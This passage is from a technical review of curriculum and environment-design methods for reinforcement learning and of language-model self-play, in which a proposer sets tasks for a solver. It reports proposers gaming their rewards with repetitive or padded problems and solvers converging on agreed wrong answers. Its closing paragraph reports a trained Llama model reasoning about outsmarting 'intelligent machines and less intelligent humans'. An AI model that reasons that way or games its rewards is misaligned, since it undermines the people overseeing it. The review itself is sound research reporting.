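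In UACER, Wu and colleagues, from the same group, instead train a larger set of critics and combine their predictions. Early in training, the combination encourages exploration by favouring actions on which the critics disagree, and later it becomes more cautious. They report better overall performance than QARL. UACER and RACER both treat poor value estimates as a separate cause of instability that limiting the adversary's force wouldn't fix.

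## Do trained adversaries beat simpler ways of choosing environments?

In Mediratta's maze tests, the best stabilised version of PAIRED roughly matched level curation, which trains no generator. Curation takes little compute and is hard to beat in small environments, but it can only keep levels that random search finds.

### How level curation works

Prioritised level replay (PLR), which Minqi Jiang and coauthors introduced in 2021, keeps a buffer of up to a few thousand levels. In each round, the algorithm randomly does one of two things:

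1. It draws a new random level, lets the agent play it and scores it, for example with a regret estimate. If the score beats the lowest one in the buffer, the new level takes that place.
2. It draws a level from the buffer, trains the agent on it and updates its score.

The chance of replaying a level is proportional to $(1/\text{rank})^{1/\beta}$, where rank is the level's rank in the buffer. With three levels and $\beta = 1$, the chances are 55, 27 and 18 per cent. With $\beta = 0.3$, they are 89, 9 and 2 per cent. Using ranks instead of raw scores prevents one level with an extreme score from dominating the training. The algorithm also favours levels that the agent hasn't played for a long time, so that the agent doesn't forget them.

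The original PLR also trains the agent on the new random levels. Robust PLR uses those levels only for scoring, so the agent learns only from levels the algorithm has selected. The agent therefore has to play more for the same number of updates. In experiments by Cho and colleagues, 20,000 updates took 165 million steps with Robust PLR and 82 million with a method that trains on everything the agent plays.

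ACCEL, which Jack Parker-Holder and colleagues published in 2022, adds level editing to Robust PLR. It often starts with very simple levels, such as empty rooms. After each replay it makes a few random changes to some of the levels, such as adding a wall or moving the goal, and scores the edited levels. Small changes can accumulate into a level that a random generator would almost never produce.

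Sampling for Learnability (SFL), the method from Rutherford's team, regularly replaces its whole buffer. In one typical configuration, it tests the agent on 25,000 random levels every 100 updates and keeps the 1,000 with success rates closest to 50%.

None of these methods needs a generator network or a second agent, which saves a lot of computation. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Harry Mead and colleagues timed maze runs on the same type of graphics card. A run took about 6 hours with ACCEL, 7 with PLR and 11 with SFL, compared with 24 with PAIRED.

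Random sampling is likely to miss useful levels when they are rare. A batch of 25,000 random levels has only a 2 per cent chance of including the one-in-a-million layout with a full row of ten walls. PLR has the same problem, because it can't replay a level it has never drawn. ACCEL could build the row one wall at a time, but only if the intermediate levels score well enough to stay in the buffer.

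### Building the level while the agent plays

Mead's team tested this weakness with mazes that contain a key and a locked door. In most random layouts the agent can ignore both, because the door acts as another piece of wall. The agent needs the key only when the door blocks every route to the goal.

Their alternative is a trained generator called DEGen (Dynamic Environment Generation). The agent sees only a five-by-five area in front of it, so the generator doesn't have to build the rest of the maze yet. When new cells come into view, the generator makes each one in turn a wall, the goal, the key, the door or an empty space. The agent can move again once every visible cell is set.

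This makes it easier to tell which choices mattered. Many regret estimates have the form

$$\text{Regret} \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} G_t,$$

where $G_t$ is a score for one of the agent's steps. A generator that finishes the maze in advance gets this average as a single reward at the end. DEGen's generator gets the scores in portions during the episode. If it fills new cells before the agent's first and sixth steps, it gets the scores for steps one to five before the second batch of choices. It also never spends effort on parts of the maze that the agent doesn't see.

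DEGen's generator is an adversary that acts step by step, like the one that pushes a robot in RARL. At a fork, it can wait until the agent turns, then build a dead end in that direction and put the goal on the other side. No agent could avoid the resulting regret, because the goal had no location when the agent turned. DEGen doesn't rule out such mazes, but the experiments below suggest that they don't ruin training.

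DEGen also required a new score. Positive value loss is high when the agent does better than it predicted, but on hard levels the agent tends to do worse. MaxMC is high only if the agent makes at least one very good attempt, which is also unlikely on a hard level. Mead's team therefore proposed maximised negative advantage (MNA), which is high when the agent's prospects fall during an episode.

Suppose the agent predicts a return of 0.5 at the start of a maze, 0.8 after its first move and 0.2 after its second, and then fails. There is no discounting, and only success earns a reward. If the predictions are correct and the maze is deterministic, the agent could repeat its first move and then carry on as usual, which would earn 0.8 on average. The best policy must earn at least that much, so the regret at the start is at least $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$. In general,

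$$\text{Regret} \;\ge\; \max_{k}\Big[\sum_{j<k}\gamma^j r_j + \gamma^k V(s_k)\Big] - V(s_0).$$

The agent's predictions contain errors in practice, so MNA combines this comparison with others that replace the prediction with what happened over the next few steps. Over the whole failed episode, the gap would be $0.8 - 0 = 0.8$. Positive value loss would be zero because every prediction was too high.

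The agent can also expect to do well in an impossible maze and then fail. MNA avoids scoring such mazes highly by giving zero to any level the agent has never solved. Like learnability, it therefore can't distinguish an impossible level from a solvable one that the agent has yet to solve.

### When a trained generator wins

The table shows the percentage of hand-designed test mazes that the agents solved, averaged over eight training runs. In the last three columns, the test mazes all require the key and stay the same size, but the training mazes get larger.

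| Method and score | No key, 13×13 | Key, 13×13 | Key, 17×17 | Key, 21×21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 76 | 52 | – | – |
| SFL | 88 | 68 | – | – |
| PLR, MaxMC | 83 | 29 | – | – |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 86 | 72 | – | – |
| PLR, MNA | 92 | 84 | 77 | 43 |
| ACCEL, MNA | 91 | 90 | 57 | 31 |
| Generator builds maze in advance, MNA | 34 | 8 | – | – |
| DEGen, MNA | 96 | 93 | 78 | 80 |

In the small mazes, the score used to choose levels mattered more than the generator. Replacing MaxMC with MNA raised PLR's solve rate on the key mazes from 29 to 84 per cent, while DEGen was only 3 points ahead of ACCEL when both used the same score. PLR with positive value loss solved 3 per cent, far less than training on random levels did, so curating with a bad score can be much worse than not curating at all.

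DEGen clearly beat PLR only in the largest mazes. At 21×21, agents trained with DEGen solved almost twice as many test mazes as those trained with PLR. The two methods tied at 17×17, although Mead and colleagues describe DEGen as substantially better in larger mazes generally. The 21×21 result is the strongest for a trained generator over curation, and it comes from the kind of environment where random search should struggle.

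DEGen needed both of its new parts. With MaxMC or positive value loss instead of MNA, it did no better than random levels and usually did worse. When it used MNA but built the maze in advance, the generator produced little variety and did far worse than random levels.

DEGen took about 26 hours per run in the 13×13 mazes, nearly four times as long as PLR. Every method received the same number of agent updates rather than the same computing time, so PLR might have closed the small gaps if it had also trained for 26 hours. Mead's team accept that replay may be preferable in small environments.

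Mead's team also tested the methods on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto marked squares. Agents trained using ACCEL with MaxMC solved 51 per cent of the test puzzles, compared with 49 per cent for DEGen, 2 per cent for SFL and none for random levels. Most random puzzles are impossible, because a single unreachable box is enough to make one so. ACCEL could add boxes one pair at a time, so it could increase the difficulty gradually. With MNA instead of MaxMC, ACCEL's result fell to 21 per cent. The team suspect that MNA helps less where most solvable random levels are already hard.

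DEGen depends on a simple link between the level and what the agent sees. In a maze, each visible square is one cell of the level. In a three-dimensional game or a robot simulator, it is harder to work out which parameters affect the current view. Mead's team suggest using a learned world model, which generates the agent's observations directly, but they haven't tested this.

### Steering a diffusion model by regret

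*Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models* (Chung et al., 2024) introduces ADD, a method that generates levels with a diffusion model. Such a model learns to turn random noise into realistic samples through many small corrections. ADD first trains the model on random levels. A second network learns to predict the agent's returns in a level, and these predictions give a regret estimate that is differentiable with respect to the level. At each correction, ADD also moves the unfinished level in the direction that raises the estimated regret.

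If this guidance were exact, the levels would follow the distribution

$$p(\theta) \;\propto\; p_{\text{random}}(\theta)\; e^{\omega\,\text{Regret}(\theta)},$$

where $\omega$ sets the strength of the guidance. This has the same form as the adversary's best response in NCC, but covers all the levels that the diffusion model can produce instead of a fixed list. The diffusion model itself doesn't have to learn from the agent's results, so it avoids the sparse rewards that trouble PAIRED's generator. Only the network that predicts returns has to keep up with the agent.

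Cho and colleagues compared ADD with curation in their work on TRACED. They used 12 test mazes, with ten runs per method, and six BipedalWalker test terrains, with five. BipedalWalker is a simulated two-legged robot that has to cross pits, stumps, stairs and rough ground. Eight parameters set the terrain, and the highest possible return is 300. The updates in the table are the agent's.

| Method | Mazes solved, 10,000 updates | Mazes solved, 20,000 updates | Walker return, 10,000 updates | Walker return, 20,000 updates |
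|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 23% | 41% | 3 | −2 |
| Robust PLR | 45% | 65% | 6 | −2 |
| ADD | 28% | 55% | 14 | 15 |
| ACCEL | 54% | 60% | 50 | 63 |
| TRACED | 66% | – | 90 | – |

ADD looks weak in the mazes after 10,000 updates, but by then it had used less than half as many steps as ACCEL, which also uses steps to score levels without training on them. Compared by steps, the two performed about equally well, with ADD solving 55 per cent of the mazes after 82 million steps and ACCEL solving 54 per cent after 93 million. But ADD took 45 hours to reach that point, compared with 13 for ACCEL.

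On BipedalWalker, ACCEL did much better than ADD even with a similar number of steps, while Robust PLR did no better than random terrain. ACCEL started with nearly flat ground and gradually edited it to be harder, which may explain more of its success than the regret score does. Cho's team warns that some baseline scores may differ from the published ones because they collected data with fewer parallel copies of the environment than the original ACCEL study did.

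### Better scores for the same search

TRACED keeps ACCEL's search and changes only how it scores levels. Besides the model's prediction error, which Cho's team add to positive value loss, TRACED measures "co-learnability". This is meant to show whether training on one level helps the agent with others. After training on a level, the method records how much the estimated regret falls on the levels it replays next:

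$$\text{co-learnability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(D_j^{\text{before}} - D_j^{\text{after}}\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of levels in the next round, and the two $D_j$ terms are the regret estimates for level $j$ before and after that round. If the estimates for two replayed levels fall from 0.6 to 0.5 and from 0.4 to 0.3, the score is 0.1. But the formula gives that score to every level from the previous round, so the score doesn't show which of them helped. The score also includes any general improvement that happens at the same time.

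When Cho's team removed co-learnability, the share of mazes solved fell from 70 to 65 per cent, with standard errors of 3 to 4 points. When they removed the prediction error instead, the share fell to 40 per cent, below ACCEL's 49 per cent in the same comparison. Most of the gain in the mazes therefore seems to come from the prediction error. On BipedalWalker, removing either part lowered the average return, but the standard errors were large.

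TRACED's main advantage is speed. After 10,000 updates, it solved about as many mazes as Robust PLR did after 20,000. Cho's team stopped there because a single longer run showed TRACED's success rate fluctuating after its peak, as ACCEL's also did. In a navigation task with several robots, TRACED performed about as well as SFL, but this comparison used only three runs and a fifth of SFL's original training.

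*PACE* replaces the regret estimate altogether. For each new level, it makes a trial update of the agent's weights and measures how far they move. The score comes from a first-order approximation. If the agent takes a plain gradient step of size $\alpha$, then $\phi_{\text{new}} - \phi_{\text{old}} = \alpha\nabla_\phi J$, and the expected gain is

$$J(\phi_{\text{new}}) - J(\phi_{\text{old}}) \;\approx\; \nabla_\phi J^\top(\phi_{\text{new}}-\phi_{\text{old}}) \;=\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\|\phi_{\text{new}}-\phi_{\text{old}}\|^2 .$$

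If the gradient has length 0.5 and $\alpha = 0.1$, the weights move by 0.05 and the predicted gain is $0.05^2/0.1 = 0.025$.

This score is closely related to learnability. In the earlier example with a single weight, the gradient was $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate, so PACE's score is $\alpha\,[p(1-p)]^2$. This ranks levels in the same order as learnability but needs no separate test episodes. It also shares learnability's problem with the T-mazes, where the agent can't see whether the goal is on the left or right. Training on a maze with the goal on the left changes the weights, and training on its mirror image changes them back, so both mazes keep a high score although the agent learns nothing lasting.

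The derivation assumes an exact gradient and a plain gradient step. Real training uses PPO, noisy samples and an optimiser that rescales the gradient, so a large change in the weights doesn't always mean a large improvement. The paper presents the formula as motivation rather than a description of practice.

PACE solved 83 per cent of 12 test mazes on average over ten runs, compared with 70 per cent for PLR and 65 per cent for both Robust PLR and ACCEL. The comparison didn't include a trained generator. The researchers chose their settings using the same 12 mazes, so PACE's score is probably somewhat too high.

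### When random levels are enough

The survival game Craftax gives a different picture of curation. The agent has to gather resources, make tools and fight its way through several floors. In the *PACE* experiments, each agent played for about a billion steps, and ten runs per method gave these average rewards in 20 test worlds:

| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| PACE | 31.2 |
| Random levels | 27.7 |
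| PLR | 25.4 |
| Robust PLR | 23.8 |
| ACCEL | 22.7 |

Training on random levels beat ACCEL in all 20 worlds and PLR in 17 of them. The paper's main text calls Robust PLR the strongest competitor, which conflicts with the paper's detailed results. The agent trained on random levels had its own, lower learning rate, and this careful tuning may have helped it. Another likely reason is that agents can learn something from almost every random world in Craftax, so there is less to gain from choosing among them. The researchers again picked settings using the test worlds, which makes PACE's lead less certain.

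Random levels also work better in mazes when the agent trains longer. The next table compares three studies that used similar but not identical test mazes. The step counts are for random levels and are calculated from each study's settings.

| Study | Training steps | Random levels | Level replay | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | 82 million | 41% | 65% | 60% |
| *PACE* | 245 million | 60% | 65% | 65% |
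| Mead and colleagues | 3.9 billion | 76% | 83% | 86% |

Replay's lead over random levels is 24 points in the study with the shortest training and 5 to 7 points in the others. The studies also differ in their software, network sizes and numbers of walls, so training time may not be the only cause. But part of curation's advantage in these mazes may be that agents learn faster, not that they end up much better. The key mazes are an exception, because agents trained on random levels were still far behind there even after long training.

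The same differences make it unsafe to compare scores from separate papers. In the three studies, agents trained on random levels solved the same standard 16-room test maze in 51, 79 and 100 per cent of attempts. That range is wider than most gaps between methods within a study.

### Can regret prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal?

Rare levels also matter because an agent may learn a goal that works in nearly all of its training levels but isn't the one the designer intended. In new situations it then competently pursues the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies whether an adversary can prevent this.

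Their main example is a mouse that gets a reward for finding cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so the mouse can do well by always going there. Only levels with the cheese elsewhere distinguish the "proxy goal" of reaching the corner from the true goal. Let $\alpha$ be the share of these distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share in later use. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and in every distinguishing level a policy that is perfect for the proxy goal can lose more than $C$.

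The first theorem concerns ordinary training for the highest average return. If training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may produce a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly and loses more than $\beta C$ in use. Such a policy loses at most 1 in each distinguishing training level and nothing in the others, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. If 1 per cent of the training levels are distinguishing, the mouse loses at most 0.01 in training. If the cheese is later always elsewhere and $C = 0.5$, the mouse loses more than 0.5. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often.

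The second theorem, on minimax regret, states that any policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible also has a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best under every distribution of levels. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level, so a single policy could act optimally in each one and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. The trained policy's regret is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, including those where the designer later uses it.

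If the agent can't see the whole level, the guarantee weakens by the amount of regret that no policy can avoid, as in the T-mazes. It also weakens in proportion to any error by the adversary. More importantly, the theorem assumes that training has nearly solved the minimax problem. It doesn't show that any current algorithm can solve that problem, which is much harder than getting a good average.

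Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms: random levels, Robust PLR and ACCEL. They varied $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 10 per cent, with 0 and 100 per cent as baselines, then tested the agents on distinguishing levels. Besides the corner maze, they used one where the cheese usually lies on a dish and one where the mouse collects keys to open chests. In the keys maze, the mouse trains mostly with 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key makes sense. The test has 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that has come to value keys for themselves wastes time collecting more than it needs.

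Agents trained on random levels pursued the wrong goal in the corner and key mazes unless at least about 10 per cent of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish maze, 1 per cent was enough. The regret methods usually picked distinguishing levels much more often than chance and needed fewer of them. In the corner maze, agents trained with any of these methods learned the true goal when 1 per cent of the levels were distinguishing, and with some methods a lower share was enough.

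ACCEL with exact regret did best, avoiding the problem in all three environments at every share above zero. Exact regret requires calculating the best possible return in each level. In the key maze, this meant checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests, which would be impossible in most larger environments.

The more realistic version, which estimates the best possible return from the agent's best attempt so far, failed in the key maze. Suppose a level has three chests, and the mouse now opens one every time but has never opened more. Ignoring discounting, the estimated regret is 0 and the true regret is 2. The estimate was therefore too low on exactly the levels the agent needed, and training with ACCEL did worse than training on random levels. Abdel Sadek's team think ACCEL's editing made the problem worse because it gave the adversary more freedom to optimize a misleading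 score.

All the regret methods also had more trouble as distinguishing levels became rarer. Robust PLR can't replay a distinguishing level it has never drawn, and in the main experiments ACCEL's edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese, ACCEL could learn the true goal even with no distinguishing levels in the original distribution.

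These experiments support choosing levels by regret, but none of them used a trained generator. A generator like DEGen might find rare distinguishing levels more easily. But if the designer's reward function is wrong in those levels, a better adversary will train the agent more thoroughly on the wrong goal.

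## What happens when language models design the environments?

The generators described so far choose from options that a programmer listed, such as walls, keys or forces. A language model can write a whole environment as a program, or state a problem in words, so it can add obstacles that nobody listed. Some researchers keep the language model fixed, let it write many environments, and use a game against the agent to decide which ones to keep. Others train the language model itself and reward it according to how a solver does on the tasks the model sets.

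### COvolve: a fixed model writes levels and policies

Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, had GPT-5.2 write both sides of the game in Python. The agent is a program that turns observations into actions, and no network weights change. The game starts from a simple level, and each round has four steps:

1. GPT-5.2 writes several variants of the current best policy. The variant with the highest success rate in the newest level joins an archive of policies.
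2. Every archived policy plays every archived level 100 times, and the success rates fill a payoff table.
3. A linear program finds the mixture of policies with the highest worst-case success rate over the archived levels.
4. GPT-5.2 writes several variants of the newest level, with the policies, their weights in the mixture and the current score in its prompt. The variant where the mixture does worst joins the archive of levels.

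If $m_{ij}$ is the success rate of policy $i$ in level $j$, the third step solves

$$p^* = \arg\max_p \min_j \sum_i p_i\, m_{ij}.$$

The agent draws one policy from this mixture at the start of each episode. The mixture is meant to stop the agent from forgetting earlier levels, as training against old opponents does in self-play. Suppose the archive holds two levels and two policies:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Worst case |
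|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| New policy | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Half and half | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| One third old, two thirds new | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The new policy has lost some of the old one's performance on level 1. Using the old policy in a third of the episodes raises the worst case from 0.50 to 0.67 but lowers the average over both levels from 0.70 to 0.67. If the new policy were at least as good as the old one on every level, the old one could be dropped without loss.

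This is a minimax game, so an impossible level would be the adversary's best move. Sygkounas and colleagues prevent this with handwritten checks. In the mazes, a search confirms that the agent can reach the goal and the keys it needs. In a two-dimensional navigation task, a similar check accounts for the agent's width. The researchers suggest that regret could replace these checks in the future.

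### How well the mixture worked

The levels became harder. Mazes grew from empty grids into layouts with several locked doors, and a driving task went from empty roads to dense traffic with erratic drivers. When GPT-5.2 tried to write a policy for the hardest level without the intermediate levels, it failed in all three domains.

The latest policy alone often did worse on earlier archived levels, while the mixture kept its performance. That comparison is biased towards the mixture, because the linear program chose the mixture's weights using those same levels. Sygkounas and colleagues also tested the policies on standard levels outside the archive. The table shows average success rates over two runs.

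| Test | Latest policy | Equal mixture of all policies | COvolve's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with six rooms | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a door and key | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a locked room | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Driving in a new town | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

The mazes were easier than the archived ones, and the latest policy alone solved them all. In the new town the mixture led by 9 points, but this is weak evidence because there were only two runs, with standard deviations of 5 and 9 points. The equal mixture did badly everywhere, so keeping old policies helps only if the weights are well chosen.

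Ordinary reinforcement learning did far worse on the generated mazes. Two standard methods solved 12 and 69 per cent of episodes in the first maze and none in two later ones. But the best policy that GPT-5.2 wrote for the mazes runs A*, a route-finding algorithm, and replans at every step. Much of its advantage therefore comes from the language model's prior knowledge of planning. The experiments also didn't compare COvolve with level curation or a trained generator, so they can't show whether it chooses levels better than those methods.

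### Training the model that sets the tasks

In a proposer-solver system, the proposer is a language model that learns by reinforcement to write tasks, and the solver learns to answer them. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a single model in both roles. As proposer, the model writes a short Python program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. For example, a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates turns the input [3, 1, 3] into the output [1, 3]. As solver, the model has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or write the program from examples. Python checks each answer, and any input that gives the right output counts as correct.

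If $\bar r$ is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward for a valid task is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, dropped the Python check so that the proposer could write mathematics problems in ordinary language. They trained two separate copies of a model in turn. The solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label, whether or not it is correct. With $\hat p$ for the share of answers that match the label, the proposer earns

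$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - 2\,|\hat p - \tfrac12| - r_{\text{rep}}\big),$$

where $r_{\text{rep}}$ is a penalty for similar wording within a batch. The solver then trains only on questions where three to seven of the ten answers agree with the label.

### Are the proposers adversaries?

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler reward, 1 minus the solver's accuracy. The table compares the three rewards for eight attempts, leaving out R-Zero's repetition penalty. For R-Zero, the first column is the share of answers that match the most common one, so it can't be zero.

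| Successful attempts | 1 minus accuracy | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's accuracy and both sides are scored against the true answer, their average rewards on a task always add up to 1, so the game is zero-sum apart from that constant. Absolute Zero uses the same minimax game, except that neither side gets a reward on tasks that the solver never solves, so the proposer gains nothing from impossible tasks.

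Zhao and colleagues write that their reward is highest for tasks of moderate difficulty, but by the formula a single success in eight earns more than four. Chance partly reconciles the two. If the solver's true success rate is $p$ and it makes $n$ independent attempts, the proposer's expected reward is

$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n ,$$

because a very hard task often produces no success at all and then earns nothing. With eight attempts the expected reward peaks at a success rate of about 26 per cent, and with 64 attempts at about 6 per cent. The more carefully the system measures difficulty, the more adversarial the proposer becomes.

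Without the repetition penalty, R-Zero's reward ranks questions in the same order as learnability, but it measures how often the solver's answers agree rather than how often they are correct. As with learnability, the game isn't zero-sum because both sides can gain at once, and an equilibrium would not guarantee that the solver can handle the hardest questions.

Absolute Zero and the system of Pu and colleagues also use one set of weights for both roles, so training one role changes the other. This rules out computing a best response for one role while the other stays fixed, a step that the convergence proofs for two-player games require.

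### How much comes from training the proposer?

Absolute Zero raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on standard coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Its new score was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems people had collected. The gain was 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 13.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter model.

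A solver can also improve by practising on tasks from a proposer that gets no training of its own. Both teams tested this, using different sets of tests:

| System and model size | Before training | Untrained proposer | Trained proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, 7 billion | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| R-Zero, 4 billion | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, 8 billion | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |

The untrained proposer accounts for 80 per cent of the gain in Absolute Zero, and for 33 and 68 per cent in the two R-Zero cases. Training the proposer helped in all three cases, but in two of them most of the improvement would have come without it. In Absolute Zero, the "untrained" proposer changed somewhat because it shares its weights with the solver.

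### Do the gains last?

R-Zero's gains came early. The next table gives the average mathematics score after each round. For the 4-billion-parameter model after three rounds, Huang and colleagues report two averages, 49.9 (used in the previous table) and 49.1 (used here).

| Parameters | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
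| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

The largest model gained 5.5 of its 6.5 points in the first round and lost 2.6 in the fourth. All three models still finished well above their starting scores.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test, of 200 rounds, in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. Their solver tries to prove as many as possible of 3,323 fixed theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. For each unproved theorem, the proposer writes a related but easier one. The proposer's score is 1 minus the solver's success rate on the new problem, or zero if the solver always fails or the problem is among the easiest 30 per cent of the batch. A third copy of the model, the Guide, scores how relevant and clearly stated the new problem is, and the proposer's reward is the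 product of the two scores.

The system improved throughout. After 6.3 million generated attempts, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the theorems than a related 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. The solver had practised on these theorems, so the result shows how many it could prove through repeated attempts, not whether its skill transfers to new problems.

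A frozen proposer did worse here than a trained one because the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the frozen proposer produced. The solver can also cause training to stall. With one common training method, its answers became nearly deterministic, so it solved each problem either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning.

### Wrong labels

When the most common answer serves as the label, a solver that makes the same mistake six times out of ten gets a reward for repeating it. Such wrong labels become more common as R-Zero's questions get harder. Huang and colleagues treated GPT-4o's answers as correct and found that the share of correct labels fell from 79 per cent in the first round to 63 per cent in the third. With Gemini as the judge, it fell from 71 to 49 per cent, and then to 42 per cent in the fourth round.

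Wrong labels don't fully explain the later decline. The smallest model began to get worse when 71 per cent of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model reached its best score with only 49 per cent correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-generated data also reduces variety and amplifies a model's biases. When one model played both roles with shared weights, 63 per cent of the labels were correct in the first round instead of 71, and its score fell after that round.

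### Tasks without a definite answer

A Python program can give different outputs on different runs, for example by printing a set in an unpredictable order. No solver can reliably predict the output of such a program, just as no agent can escape a maze with a sealed exit. Absolute Zero runs each program twice and rejects it if it crashes or the outputs differ.

Pu and colleagues switched this filter on and off while varying the rewards. The solver was rewarded either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its own other attempts. They repeated the experiment in a tiny language with 15 operators, where every valid program outputs exactly one integer. The table shows the solver's final accuracy, with ranges where they also varied how the proposer's tasks were scored.

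| Solver's reward | Filter | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| True output | Off | 0.002–0.006 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Agreement | Off | 0.002–0.007 | 0.18–0.38 |

Without the filter, training failed in two ways. Solvers rewarded for the true output collapsed only in Python, where ambiguous programs filled the training data. Solvers rewarded for agreement got worse in both languages because they learned to give the same wrong answer every time. In Python, they reached almost complete agreement and almost zero accuracy within about 200 steps.

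The filter prevented both failures under every reward tested. With the agreement reward, letting through 20 per cent of the invalid programs lowered accuracy only from 0.67 to 0.65, but letting through 40 per cent lowered it to 0.004. All these results come from one model with 4 billion parameters.

Valid tasks can still run out. Late in training, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposals were usable, mainly because few were suitably difficult for the solver. The solver then trained on stored tasks for a while and stopped improving.

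### Repetitive and useless problems

R-Zero's repetition penalty compares only the wording of questions, and only within one batch. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Diverse* that the penalty fell during training while the questions became more repetitive. The proposer returned to ideas from earlier rounds and rewrote the same problem with new details, such as cars and wheels instead of chickens and rabbits. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) also reports that proposers settle early on a few templates that reliably cause errors, and that standard measures of word variety don't detect this.

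R-Diverse translates each question into a program that would solve it and penalises programs that resemble any from earlier rounds. It also mixes old questions into the solver's training. In a short test of five rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model's average reached 50.7 after the third round and 52.6 after the fifth, while R-Zero peaked at 49.1.

Problems can also be new, valid and hard without helping the solver learn anything useful. When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the proposer learned to write long statements joined by "or". These came to make up more than 80 per cent of its problems, compared with less than 10 per cent of the original theorems. The solver had more solvable problems to train on, yet it proved fewer of the original theorems. Its projected long-run success rate was 65.5 per cent without the Guide and 67.1 per cent with it, a gap only slightly larger than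 the projection's own variation of 1.1 points. When the proposer also no longer saw the unproved theorems, training on its problems gave no benefit over ordinary reinforcement learning.

The Guide depends on human judgement, because the researchers read problems generated in a trial run and adjusted the Guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found. Other systems give the proposer outside material to work from. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) uses a few human-written examples, and describes an earlier system, SPICE, that bases its questions on documents.

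These remedies are harder to apply where no program can check the answer. According to the survey *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), a proposer there can't reliably tell how hard its tasks are, and may alternate between trivial tasks and impossibly hard ones. Even a perfect checker evaluates only the final answer, not the reasoning behind it. A Llama model trained with Absolute Zero sometimes wrote in its reasoning about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and Zhao and colleagues conclude that such systems still need human oversight.
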